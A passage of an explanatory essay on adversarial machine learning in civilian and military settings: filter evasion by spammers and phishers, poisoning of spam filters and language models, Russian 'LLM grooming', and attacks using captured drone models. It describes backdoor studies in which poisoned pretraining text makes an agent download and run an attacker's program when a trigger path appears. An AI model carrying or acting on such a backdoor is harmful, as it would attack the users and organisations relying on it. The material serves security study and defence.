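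*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of practitioners, gives a later example. One respondent had watched users try different comments to find what would trigger the company's abuse and spam models. The users then shared what they had learned so that others could get past the models too. Spammers also send variants and keep those that work, but here the work was spread over a crowd, so nobody had to do much of it.

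Google blocked or removed over 8.3 billion ads in 2025 and blocked around 25 million advertiser accounts, according to heise online's *Google blocked over 8 billion ads with AI assistance in 2025*. Google says it stopped more than 99 percent of rule-breaking ads before anyone saw them. If that share applies to the 8.3 billion, up to 83 million ads ran before Google removed them. The account total is a better guide to the number of opponents than the ad total, though one fraudster can open many accounts.

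Platforms can make trial and error harder for attackers. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022), co-written by a Facebook employee, describes how Facebook fights spam. If somebody tries to post a pornographic picture with a link, for example, Facebook first checks whether a program is doing the posting, then whether the account is fake or stolen, and then whether it behaves like a normal user's. A model examines the picture only after these checks.

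A blocked spammer usually can't tell which check caught them, so they don't know whether to change the picture, the account or how fast they post. Facebook may also vary its response to the same post, or wait before it acts. Most research on evasion assumes an attacker who can query one model freely and see its output, and so learns much more from each attempt.

### Malware

AV-TEST, a German institute that tests antivirus products, registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. Most are variants of existing programs. Malware authors make them with software that rearranges a program's code so that it does the same damage but no longer matches the version that scanners detect. Like Gmail's figure, which counts copies, this one is therefore a poor measure of how many attackers there are.

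Malware writers also hide files from scanners. In 2020 the criminals behind Emotet, a program that opened infected computers to other malware, sent it in password-protected archives and put the password in the email. The recipient could open the archive, but a scanner on the mail server generally could not, and improving a model doesn't help if the file never reaches it in readable form.

In a 2022 discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said he was not worried about computed attacks on malware models. He argued that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without a common trace defenders could recognise, rather than finding a change that fools the model. He also asked why anyone would prioritise these attacks when plenty of existing ones already got past detection.

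### What real attackers do

The gradient in the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper is the calculation used to make adversarial patches and Lohn's "triceratops". They reviewed 88 research papers from 2019 to 2021 on attacks and defences. Of these, 63 percent used images and only 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusions.

The researchers studied a commercial system that recognises phishing pages by their appearance to see what attackers do in practice. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs that imitated the 40 most popular targets. It could not confidently classify 9,174 of them and passed these to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that might be attempts to fool the model. Most of the rest were merely unfamiliar, for instance because a company had a new logo.

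The 100 pages used crude tricks, often several at once. The attackers altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20. Thirteen pages had no logo, and one page misspelled "password" as "Passwrd". Apruzzese and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had computed these changes, but they concede that they can't be certain, since a blurred logo looks much the same whether the attacker guessed or computed the blur.

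The sample is also weak because it contained only pages that the system classified with low confidence. Analysts would not see a page if an attack led the system to classify it as harmless with high confidence. The study therefore shows what partly successful attackers do. The most successful ones may use the same tricks more carefully, or use other methods.

Other searches have also found little. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". After more than a decade of research and thousands of papers, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) still notes a "striking absence of documented cases" in which criminals caused harm with computed attacks on working systems.

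Surveys of practitioners support the same conclusion, though less clearly than their percentages suggest. Of the 139 people in Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey, 24 had seen somebody circumvent one of their AI systems. Only five described an attack on a model, and three of those were evasion. In one, job seekers sent many applications to find out what worked. The other two involved image recognition in self-driving cars, and the respondents doubted that either was deliberate.

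The largest group of respondents, 13 percent, worked in healthcare, while 11 percent worked in computer security and 5 percent in finance and insurance. Many of their models probably have no opponents. The average across such a sample could be low even if spam filters were attacked constantly and models that read X-rays never were. But a low average does refute any general claim that civilian AI is under heavy pressure.

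A second survey suggests that one reason computed attacks are rare is that few attackers have the model, which they need to compute its gradient directly. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access. Only 4.1 percent reported access that would allow white-box evasion, and 34.6 percent reported enough for black-box evasion.

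Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals for the latest survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, which adds little about attacks. Those who had studied or worked in security were more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but if the pattern is real, practitioners' worries partly reflect their training and are a poor measure of how often anyone attacks their models.

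Soldiers who use striped paint, old tyres and plywood seem to choose their methods much as phishers do. RAND tested the methods and Apruzzese and colleagues inspected what criminals had sent, yet both concluded that an attacker often has an easier option than a mathematical attack. The methods seen so far therefore give no reason to think that wartime deception is technically more advanced than phishing, although secret methods might be.

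### Opponents who want money

These cases belong in the comparison even when the attackers are criminals who want money, because criminals and wartime enemies both deliberately try to make a model err. For both, the error is a means to another end. A phisher tries to fool a filter to get a password, just as the driver of a striped truck tries to fool a drone to deliver ammunition. Some civilian opponents also have motives other than money. The people who re-edited the Christchurch video had nothing to sell, and the Belfer Center's example of someone who wants to defeat a content filter is a terrorist group with propaganda to post.

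Motive affects how far an attacker will go. The spammer in the 2004 game gives up on a message when disguising it takes more than 20 points, because another message may earn the same for fewer points. An army protecting a particular bomber can't switch to an easier target, and the bomber is worth far more than the sale of a watch. We should therefore expect armies to spend more on each attempt and criminals to make more attempts.

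It also affects which errors an attacker wants. A spammer gains nothing when a filter blocks someone else's mail, hence the zero in the table above, but an army gains a lot when the enemy fires at a plywood decoy. Civilian attackers could have reasons to cause false alarms too. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States suggest that intruders may try to flood an AI system with false positives, slow it down or make it less accurate. They describe this as an aim and don't count cases. In the documented cases of spam, fraud, banned content and malware above, the attackers wanted false negatives. Deliberate false positives are so far much better documented in war, where both sides in Ukraine have built thousands of decoys.

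### Opponents without skill

Another objection is that the huge number of civilian attackers means little because most of them are amateurs. Much of the evidence supports the claim that most are amateurs. Blurring a logo takes no expertise, and most of the messages that Gmail blocks are probably copies that had no chance of getting through.

But attackers can rely on other people's skill. The tools that Berlin describes are hard to build but easy to run, so one good engineer can equip many criminals who understand nothing about models. The users who tested comments against a moderation model shared their results for free. A filter also removes the clumsiest attempts first, so the messages its owners have to worry about come from more capable or persistent senders.

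A 2021 contest showed that attackers can make up for less skill with more attempts. The organisers asked contestants to alter the code of ten phishing pages, without changing how the pages looked, until seven detectors rated each page as probably harmless. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed only 320 queries, but they took all 42 days of the contest and relied on deep knowledge of web pages. One person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. The fourth-placed team used 9,982, probably because it had automated the work instead of reasoning through the changes.

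After each query, all four teams learned how suspicious the page still looked to the detectors, an advantage few criminals have. Apruzzese and colleagues use the contest to warn against judging an attack by the number of queries alone. The fourth team made 31 times as many queries as the winners and got the same result.

Low skill is also a poor reason to exclude spammers if the soldiers in Ukraine are counted, since painting zebra stripes on a truck is no harder than blurring a logo. A spammer also finds out much sooner than a soldier whether the trick worked.

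## Manipulated training data

If a mail provider retrains its filter on users' reports, spammers can influence it by opening accounts and reporting messages themselves. This kind of attack, called poisoning, also threatens the large language models behind chatbots, which learn from web pages that almost anyone can add to. Military models learn from smaller datasets that few outsiders can access, but the enemy decides much of what those datasets show.

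### How false examples change a model

Suppose a spam filter learns from 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones. The word "watches" appears in 100 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones, so it counts strongly against a message. A spammer's accounts then report 60 of those 100 spam messages as legitimate, which changes the labels on only 3 percent of all the messages. The word now appears in 40 of the 940 messages labelled spam and 70 of the 1,060 labelled legitimate, so it counts in a message's favour.

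Poisoning can also make a spam filter block legitimate mail. In 2008 Nelson and his co-authors made a filter unusable by controlling 1 percent of its training messages. Their "dictionary attack" fills spam with ordinary words, so the filter learns to block ordinary mail. A more focused attack kept one chosen email out of the victim's inbox 90 percent of the time.

Some attackers want a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Lohn imagines a company whose software uses past demand to allocate supplies. An attacker corrupts the records so that the software halves the next month's shipment of tank oil to Syria whenever more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan. The attacker can then cause an oil shortage by having extra screws sent to Kazakhstan. Ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

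### Two hundred and fifty documents

Earlier studies assumed that to poison a language model, an attacker needed to control a fixed share of its training text, such as 0.1 percent, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, among others, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some normal text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A poisoned model writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish.

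The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned share of the text is

*r* = *n* · *l* / *T*

where *n* is the number of poisoned documents, *l* their average length in tokens and *T* the total number of tokens. For the largest model, this gives 250 × 1,680 / 260 billion, or 0.00016 percent.

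Gibberish is useful only for sabotage, though. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that survived later training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters to do tasks by typing commands into a computer. They used poisoned text to teach the models to download and run an attacker's program whenever a request mentioned a file path containing the word "anthropic". This text made up 0.1 percent of the first training stage, and all later training was clean. The largest model still produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of test requests. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure was 10.5 percent.

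The poisoned models almost never produced the command on ordinary requests. The largest ones averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests, against 58.3 percent for a clean model, so the tests did not reveal the poisoning. Most of the successful poison was also hard to spot by reading, because it consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents that stated the rule as a fact. Fake conversations that demonstrated the behaviour were much less effective.

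But this attack took far more than 250 documents. Its documents made up 0.1 percent of the text, which is roughly half a million documents if they were about as long as those in a smaller test. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare symbols as the trigger, the model produced the command on only 1.4 percent of requests. The 250 figure is therefore a poor guide to how many documents a useful backdoor takes.

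An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this through comments on other people's websites:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

In a large public collection of web pages, 3.4 percent had comments. In a simulation, 71.9 percent of the comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters for language and quality. An attacker who chose pages at random would have to try about 190,000 to place 250 documents, while one who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300. Both figures assume that every comment section accepts the attacker's comment and that no moderator deletes it.

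Graf and colleagues also planted a preference for one company over its rival, such as one aircraft maker over another. Later training on clean data removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. About 40 percent of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and under 15 percent remained in one with 709 million. Hu and colleagues, however, found that larger models were more vulnerable. One possible reason for the difference is that an exact command tied to a trigger survives better than a general preference. Both studies trained models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

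An attacker may need to poison very few examples in later training stages. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2 percent) that teach a model to refuse harmful requests created a backdoor that worked more than 90 percent of the time. A further stage of training on clean data switched it off. Developers usually keep these examples private, so an attacker would need access to the developer or one of its suppliers.

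### False "not spam" reports

Spammers made at least four large attempts to mistrain Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, according to *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) by Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research at the time. The spammers reported huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Bursztein says that Google regularly sees such attempts and attributes them to some of the most advanced spammer groups. He does not say how many accounts the spammers used or whether any attempt succeeded.

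He recommends limiting the share of training data that comes from any one user or small group. Developers should also compare each new filter with the previous one and release it only if it correctly sorts a fixed set of known messages. A set that included some watch advertisements would reveal the spammer's trick.

Bursztein also describes a civilian case of deliberate false positives, in which people abuse reporting systems to get legitimate content penalised, sometimes to harm a competitor.

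### Websites written for chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It produced 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit cited in the AI Incident Database. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the non-profit thought the network was aimed at chatbots rather than people. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 and found that they repeated the network's claims in 33 percent of answers.

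Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less than NewsGuard did. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported the false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The citations came almost entirely from narrow questions about details that only Pravda stories covered. They blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, and for including in its count answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.

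Their criticism of the 33 percent is convincing, but their own study is small and took place on a single day. It also provides more evidence about whether grooming works than about whether anyone is attempting it. A propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would do well to write about subjects that nobody else covers. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target such data voids on purpose, and Lawfare argues that both explanations apply. The number of articles doesn't establish intent either, since Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

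Much of this may not be poisoning. A chatbot that cites a web page has often found it through a search, so the page is part of its input and the attack is closer to evasion. Meduza's headline refers to training data, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes refers to "retrieved data". Neither audit shows that Pravda articles changed what a model learned in training.

There is better evidence that ordinary state media have this effect. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents in one public training collection matched media coordinated by the Chinese state. When the researchers trained an existing model further on such media, as few as 6,400 documents made its answers in Chinese more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. But the Chinese state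 presumably wrote most of this material for its own citizens, so developers who train on it are probably affected incidentally rather than targeted.

Training data can shift towards propaganda without extra effort by propagandists. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examines state media, including independent public broadcasters, in English-language web data. Government-controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025, though state media made up only 0.19 percent of all pages by then. The latest jump happened mainly because independent outlets blocked the programs that collect web pages.

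Developers can exclude known propaganda sites from their training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) does with the Pravda network, but this offers limited protection. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network on Wikipedia. *SWARM* (2026), a study of 2,183 search results in nine languages, found that a blocklist missed most pages supporting Russian propaganda narratives because mainstream sites also carried those narratives.

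### What armies train on

To train a model to recognise enemy vehicles, an army needs pictures of them, and many of the most useful pictures show enemy territory. The enemy decides which vehicles stand in the open there, and it can put out decoys or hide a new paint scheme until the fighting starts. If a decoy howitzer fools the analyst who labels the picture, it enters the training data as a real one, and the model learns to accept similar decoys. If the analyst recognises it, the picture becomes a useful example of a decoy. The enemy controls what is in the picture but not the label, whereas the spammers who attacked Gmail tried to change the labels.

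Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes Chinese military plans to mislead an opponent's AI. The plans include slipping corrupted examples into the opponent's data and altering a vehicle's appearance, heat, radar reflection and even engine vibration so that it resembles a different type of vehicle. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers also lists backdoors. In an exercise in the Gobi Desert, one side used decoy guns and imitation signatures to draw fire from an opponent with AI-assisted targeting, and more than half of the opponent's firing units were judged destroyed. The exercise practiced evasion, but recordings of such a scene could also mislead a model trained on them.

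Armies that buy labelled data from contractors have to trust the people who label it. A dishonest worker could mislabel pictures without having to fool an analyst. Souly and colleagues warn that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who gather data for later training stages, but add that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the public web.

Armies also use open datasets and commercial models. Lohn notes that attackers could alter the public data that developers often start from. An army that adapts a commercial language model inherits the effects of any poisoned training text, which it usually can't inspect. Hu and colleagues' trigger was a file path that might appear on one organisation's computers. In principle, an attacker could choose a path typical of a defence ministry, and the model would behave normally for every other customer. Shared commercial models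 are therefore attractive targets for hostile states.

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a military model in service. Defense One describes plans, exercises and products, and the real-world poisoning cases in the NIST taxonomy are civilian. Attacks may have happened without being disclosed, since armies have good reason to keep them secret.

### Open data and guarded data

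The documented poisoning attempts targeted civilian systems, partly because civilian training data is easier to reach. Anyone can report an email as spam or post a comment, while reaching a military dataset takes a spy, a hacker or a corrupt contractor. Staging a scene for a satellite is easier, but only for an opponent that has equipment to display. Military data probably attracts fewer attempts, but from more capable attackers.

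Attackers of civilian systems also control some of the data that models learn from, as an enemy does when it controls what the camera sees. Spammers wrote the spam in a filter's training data, and malware authors wrote the malware that antivirus models learn from. An attacker who releases harmless software to mislead an antivirus model, as in Lohn's example, stages data much as an army does with decoys.

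Civilian defenders can usually correct their mistakes more easily than military ones. Gmail receives new messages and user complaints every day, while a military analyst may never learn whether the howitzer in an old satellite picture was a plywood decoy.

An army with only a few thousand pictures can have people check each one, which is impossible with billions of web pages. But a small dataset also gives each false example more influence. The 60 false reports changed the meaning of "watches" because the filter had only 2,000 messages, and they would hardly have mattered among two million. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that extra clean data offers much less protection against backdoors in language models. They did not test image detectors, so their experiments don't show how many staged pictures it would take to mislead one.

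## Captured drones and public interfaces: what attackers know about the model

An army is more likely to mislead a model with a staged scene, or hide a truck from it with paint, if it knows something about the model. Drones that recognise targets carry their models on board, so an enemy that recovers an unexploded drone may also get its model. Attackers can study civilian models without capturing any hardware, because they can download some, buy others inside a program, and query many more over the internet.

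### What survives a crash

Besides its camera and computer board, a captured drone may carry pictures of the ground along its route, a list of the kinds of object it attacks, and the model itself, which is mostly a long table of parameters. The enemy can learn something different from each part. If the camera is infrared, they know that a decoy has to give off heat, and they can learn what to hide from the list of targets. Only with the parameters can they calculate an adversarial patch for that exact model.

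To build a countermeasure from a wrecked drone, someone has to find a board that still works, read its storage, pick out the model from the other files and get it to run. They then have to design something that fools the model and make it work on a real object. RAND's researchers had the whole model and still failed to make this work on a real object above about 100 feet. The drone's operator must also still be using that model when the countermeasure is ready.

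Encryption makes the stored files unreadable without a key. It works best on a board that is switched off. A drone that flies alone has no operator to enter a password, so it has to carry the key or some way of obtaining it, and the files are only as secure as the hardware that hides the key. If the drone still starts, the enemy might not need to read the files, because they could show the camera a painted truck and see whether the software reacts.

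Erasure means the drone deletes the model when it detects that it has been lost. A crash can cut the power before the deletion finishes, and a false alarm in flight would leave the drone unable to recognise anything. If the warhead explodes, it also destroys the evidence. Neither encryption nor erasure hides which camera and computer the drone uses.

### The V2U and other opened drones

In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published an analysis of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for and select targets without a pilot. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports that the agency had captured examples, and mentions signs that Russia had used the drone since February. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes the agency's finding that the drone's computer was a Chinese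 Leetop A203 built around a Jetson Orin, a small module that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and other machines that process video.

The agency was less certain about the software. It found only one satellite-navigation module and inferred that Russia had given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming. It also thought the drone was "likely" comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the area, according to *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (Stepanenko, Trach and colleagues, 2025). An analyst who had read the navigation program would not have to guess, so the published analysis shows that Ukraine examined the hardware, but not that it recovered the model.

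Ukraine may know more than it publishes. Its analyses of captured drones appear on War&Sanctions, a government website that traces foreign parts so that other governments can block their supply. Listing a drone's chips serves that purpose, but announcing that Ukraine had copied the drone's AI model would only prompt Russia to replace it.

Most of the later cases also concern hardware:

- In June 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down a new version of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone. It had an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin, which the intelligence agency said could compare camera images with stored models to select targets, according to Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*.
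- After a Lancet came down over Kyiv in March 2026, the agency published 62 electronic components from the Lancet and a related drone. UNN's *The GUR confirmed "Lancet" debris during a Russian attack* reports that Russia was trying to add self-guidance to the Lancet with similar modules.
- In August 2026 the agency found a Jetson Orin in a new cruise missile. It said only that the module "may indicate" AI, according to *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*, a report by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET.
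- A new variant of the Geran-5, a jet-powered drone, landed almost intact in a Ukrainian field in autumn 2026. Specialists identified 93 foreign components and a unit that matches camera images to stored pictures of the route, according to UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5*. Software can match two pictures without any trained model.

### What investigators read in Zaporizhzhia

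Ukraine learned more from the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia began testing with AI guidance in May 2026. On 6 July, one flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation that made the case public.

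The computer modules had no encryption, so investigators could see the terrain images that the drone used to navigate and code that listed the kinds of object it would attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of the same investigation, adds that some of the test drones had failed to explode and were still intact. It gives propane tanks as an example of what the drone had learned to recognise, while Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* reports more cautiously that the computers "appeared" to have been trained on several types of target, including petrol stations. These accounts all depend on the New York Times, so they don't confirm each other.

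A list of target types reveals much less than the model itself would. It shows that the drone looks for propane tanks, but not which shapes or colours lead it to classify something as one. The model's parameters were probably on the same unencrypted modules, since the drone could not recognise anything without them, but none of the accounts mentions anyone copying them or running the model.

People in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. This could be a countermeasure based on the captured code, but Tom's Hardware doesn't connect the two. Local officials had also seen the drones target pumps and tanks at petrol stations, which would be reason enough to cover them. No published results show whether the sheeting works.

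In July 2026 a Russian report, Newsbash's *Когда посмотрели – были в шоке*, made a similar claim about a Ukrainian drone. It quoted the air-defence commentator Yuri Knutov as saying that Russian forces had jammed a Hornet, made it land undamaged and read its target-selection software. Knutov said that the software normally looks for tanks and armoured vehicles but may choose a bus or an ambulance when the battery runs low. Nobody has confirmed this, and Russia has an interest in accusing Ukraine of attacking ambulances. Knutov describes rules for choosing targets and does not claim that Russia used the model to design a countermeasure. Photographs of Russia's striped trucks had already been circulating for about seven weeks when the report appeared.

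Public reports show that both armies look for fallen drones and that Ukraine has read some of the files on them. They contain no confirmed case of an army recovering a model and using it to design camouflage or a decoy.

### From wreckage to countermeasure

Armies learned from captured equipment long before drones carried AI. In February 1942, British paratroopers took parts of a German Würzburg radar from Bruneval on the French coast, and scientists used them to work out how to counter it. In December 2011, Iran displayed an American RQ-170 stealth drone that had come down largely intact. Iranian officials said they had decoded its data, though outsiders could not verify this claim. Iran later showed drones of a similar shape.

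An army that has only identified a drone's computer board knows roughly how much computing the drone can do, but not which model it runs, because identical Jetson boards can hold completely different models. A radar's parts reveal more about how it behaves, such as the frequencies it can use.

In *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026), Ukrainian researchers describe how they study Russian drones. They document each drone, dismantle it, trace its parts to their manufacturers and work out what each part does. An effective countermeasure usually takes them four to six months. Russia can introduce further changes after two or three months, so it may have changed the drone one to three times before the countermeasure is ready.

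A change matters only if it affects the weakness that the countermeasure exploits. The researchers were also talking about drones in general, not image-recognition models, which can change even faster. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a fix for a military AI system takes days to weeks to develop and hours to send out as a software update. Noticing that the enemy has found a weakness may take longest, and they say this depends on luck and on how often someone checks.

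### RAND's five attackers

Before they tested patches on a Jeep, Zhang and colleagues ran a computer experiment to measure how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures in ten everyday categories such as dogs and trucks. It correctly classified 73 percent of unaltered pictures. They attacked it five times with the same method, each time giving the attacker different information.

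The method is a one-step version of the attack that turned a university building into a triceratops:

*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*(*x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the picture, *y* is its correct label and *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is. The sign of the gradient ∇*L* gives the direction to nudge each pixel, and *ε* is the size of the nudge. An attacker who doesn't have the model calculates the changes on a substitute model and hopes they transfer to the real one.

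| What the attacker has | What the attacker must supply | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the model's design nor its training data | Own pictures and a guess at the design | 18 percent |
| The design only | Own pictures | 15 percent |
| The training data only | A guess at the design | 16 percent |
| The design and the training data | A substitute trained on them | 10 percent |
| The model itself | Nothing | 8 percent |

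A model's design, or architecture, is the number and arrangement of its layers. In the test where the attacker had only the training data, the real model had 64 hidden layers and the substitute had 32. The results with the data and with the design differed by only one point, which is too little to show which helps an attacker more.

The attacker who had to guess lowered the accuracy by 55 percentage points, to 18 percent. The attacker who had the whole model lowered it by 65 points, to 8 percent, so guessing achieved about 85 percent of the larger drop. Picking one of the ten labels at random would be right about 10 percent of the time, which makes 8 percent slightly worse than chance and 18 percent not much better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that either result would be enough to disrupt a military operation.

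They also repeated the guesser's attack with heavily blurred training pictures, to imitate an enemy with a different camera. Accuracy fell to 20 percent, compared with 18 percent without the blurring, so the blurring made little difference.

If this holds for military models, an enemy can do most of the damage without capturing a drone. Capturing one would mainly save the enemy the work of collecting pictures, labeling them and training a substitute model before attacking.

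### Why ten small categories prove little

Zhang and colleagues warn that results may vary by case and advise the Defense Department to repeat the test on models it uses. The simple dataset probably made guessing easier than it would be in war. All five of RAND's attackers also knew from the start the ten categories and what kind of pictures the model received. An army facing an unfamiliar drone may not know whether it looks for propane tanks or trucks, or whether it uses an infrared camera. Ukraine has learned such facts from wreckage.

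The attack also changed every pixel in the image, which someone painting a truck can't do. Changes that barely transfer from the substitute to the real model in a digital test might not transfer at all when the truck is photographed through haze and from an unexpected angle.

A one-step attack tends to transfer well to other models but exploits a known model less thoroughly than an attack that recalculates the changes many times, so a stronger method might have widened the gap between the attacker who had the model and the one who guessed. RAND also counted any wrong answer as a success. An attacker who needs one particular mistake, such as labeling a rocket launcher as a bus, may need to know more about the model.

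However, an attacker who has the model can still fail on a real object for other reasons, as RAND found with its patches on the Jeep. So the experiment gives some reason to doubt that secrecy protects a model well, but it doesn't show how much an army loses with each captured drone.

### Keeping spare models

An army that fears its model will be captured can prepare replacements. Zhang and colleagues describe a defence called shelved models, in which the developer divides the training data into several parts and trains a separate model on each. The army uses one and keeps the others in reserve. When it learns that the enemy has the first model, it switches to the second, so the enemy must again attack a model it has never seen.

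The drawback is that each model is trained on less data. Under the guesser's attack, a single model trained on all the data was right 18 percent of the time, while three models each trained on a third of the data were right only 10 to 12 percent of the time. That is barely better than the 8 percent for a single model that the enemy has captured.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when the defence is worthwhile. Let *q* be the chance that the enemy captures the model and uses it in an attack. The average accuracy under attack of the single model is

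18 · (1 − *q*) + 8 · *q* = 18 − 10 · *q*

The spare models do better only if this is below 10 to 12 percent, which requires *q* to be above 60 to 80 percent. This fits Zhang and colleagues' advice to use spare models only when a model is very likely to be stolen.

The estimate favours the defence because it assumes that the army notices the loss and switches models before the enemy attacks. It also assumes that the enemy learns nothing about the new model from the captured one. But the two may share a design, and in RAND's test, knowing the design lowered accuracy by three more points.

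Attack drones are likely to be captured, so an army that switches to a spare model after each capture can quickly run out. In May 2025 Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 drones a day, apparently V2Us, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Each flight gives Ukraine a chance to recover an intact board, and one board is enough to expose the model if all the drones run the same one. If the army has three models, all of them will have been exposed by the third capture. It would do better to retrain its model regularly on all its data, whether or not it knows of a capture.

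Zhang and colleagues also tried scrambling the pixels of each picture before passing it to the model, in a way that would be hard for the enemy to copy. This made attacks much less effective, but the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures dropped by 20 percent because image recognition relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels. A drone also has to carry the scrambling program on board, so an enemy who captured the drone could obtain the program along with the model.

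### Models that attackers can download or buy

Many civilian attackers also get hold of the model, and they do so legally, although the Belfer Center report treats capture as a purely military problem.

Some companies release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Attackers then have white-box access from the first day and can test attacks on their own computers as often as they like. The company can't see these tests or take back the copies. A business that builds a customer-service chatbot on an open-weight model often trains the model further, so attackers have a closely related model rather than an exact copy. RAND's results suggest that a related model can be enough to develop attacks that work on the chatbot.

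When software runs on customers' own machines, attackers are in much the same position as an army that has captured a working drone. An antivirus program may encrypt its model, but the model has to run on the customer's computer, where a malware author can test against it offline. Antivirus companies limit this by keeping some checks on their own servers and updating the software often. But the malware author can download each update, while Ukraine has to wait until it recovers another drone to examine the next version.

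Public services such as email filters and chatbots keep the model on the company's computers, so attackers have only black-box access: they can see the model's outputs but not its internals. They can still train a substitute model on those outputs, which gives them an advantage over the attacker RAND describes, who had to guess without ever querying the real model.

Most civilian systems are less open than these examples suggest. In the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, few practitioners reported that outsiders had enough access for white-box evasion, and only about a third reported enough for black-box evasion. A bank's fraud model, for instance, shows a thief little more than whether a payment was accepted.

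### Who knows more, and who can test more

Attackers can test their attacks more easily on civilian systems than on military ones. The winning entry in the 2021 phishing contest used 320 queries, which a program can send to an online service in a short time, though the company may notice and respond. Many members of the public also try repeatedly to attack chatbots.

Soldiers can learn by watching which vehicles the drones attack, but slowly. At 30 to 50 flights a day, 320 flights would take 6 to 11 days, even if every drone passed over a test vehicle and clearly attacked or ignored it. Many would crash or fly elsewhere, and a failed test could destroy a truck. The contestants also saw a score after each query, whereas a truck may survive by luck.

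A captured drone that still works could remove much of this disadvantage, because an army could test hundreds of painted trucks against it behind the lines. No public report describes anyone doing this.

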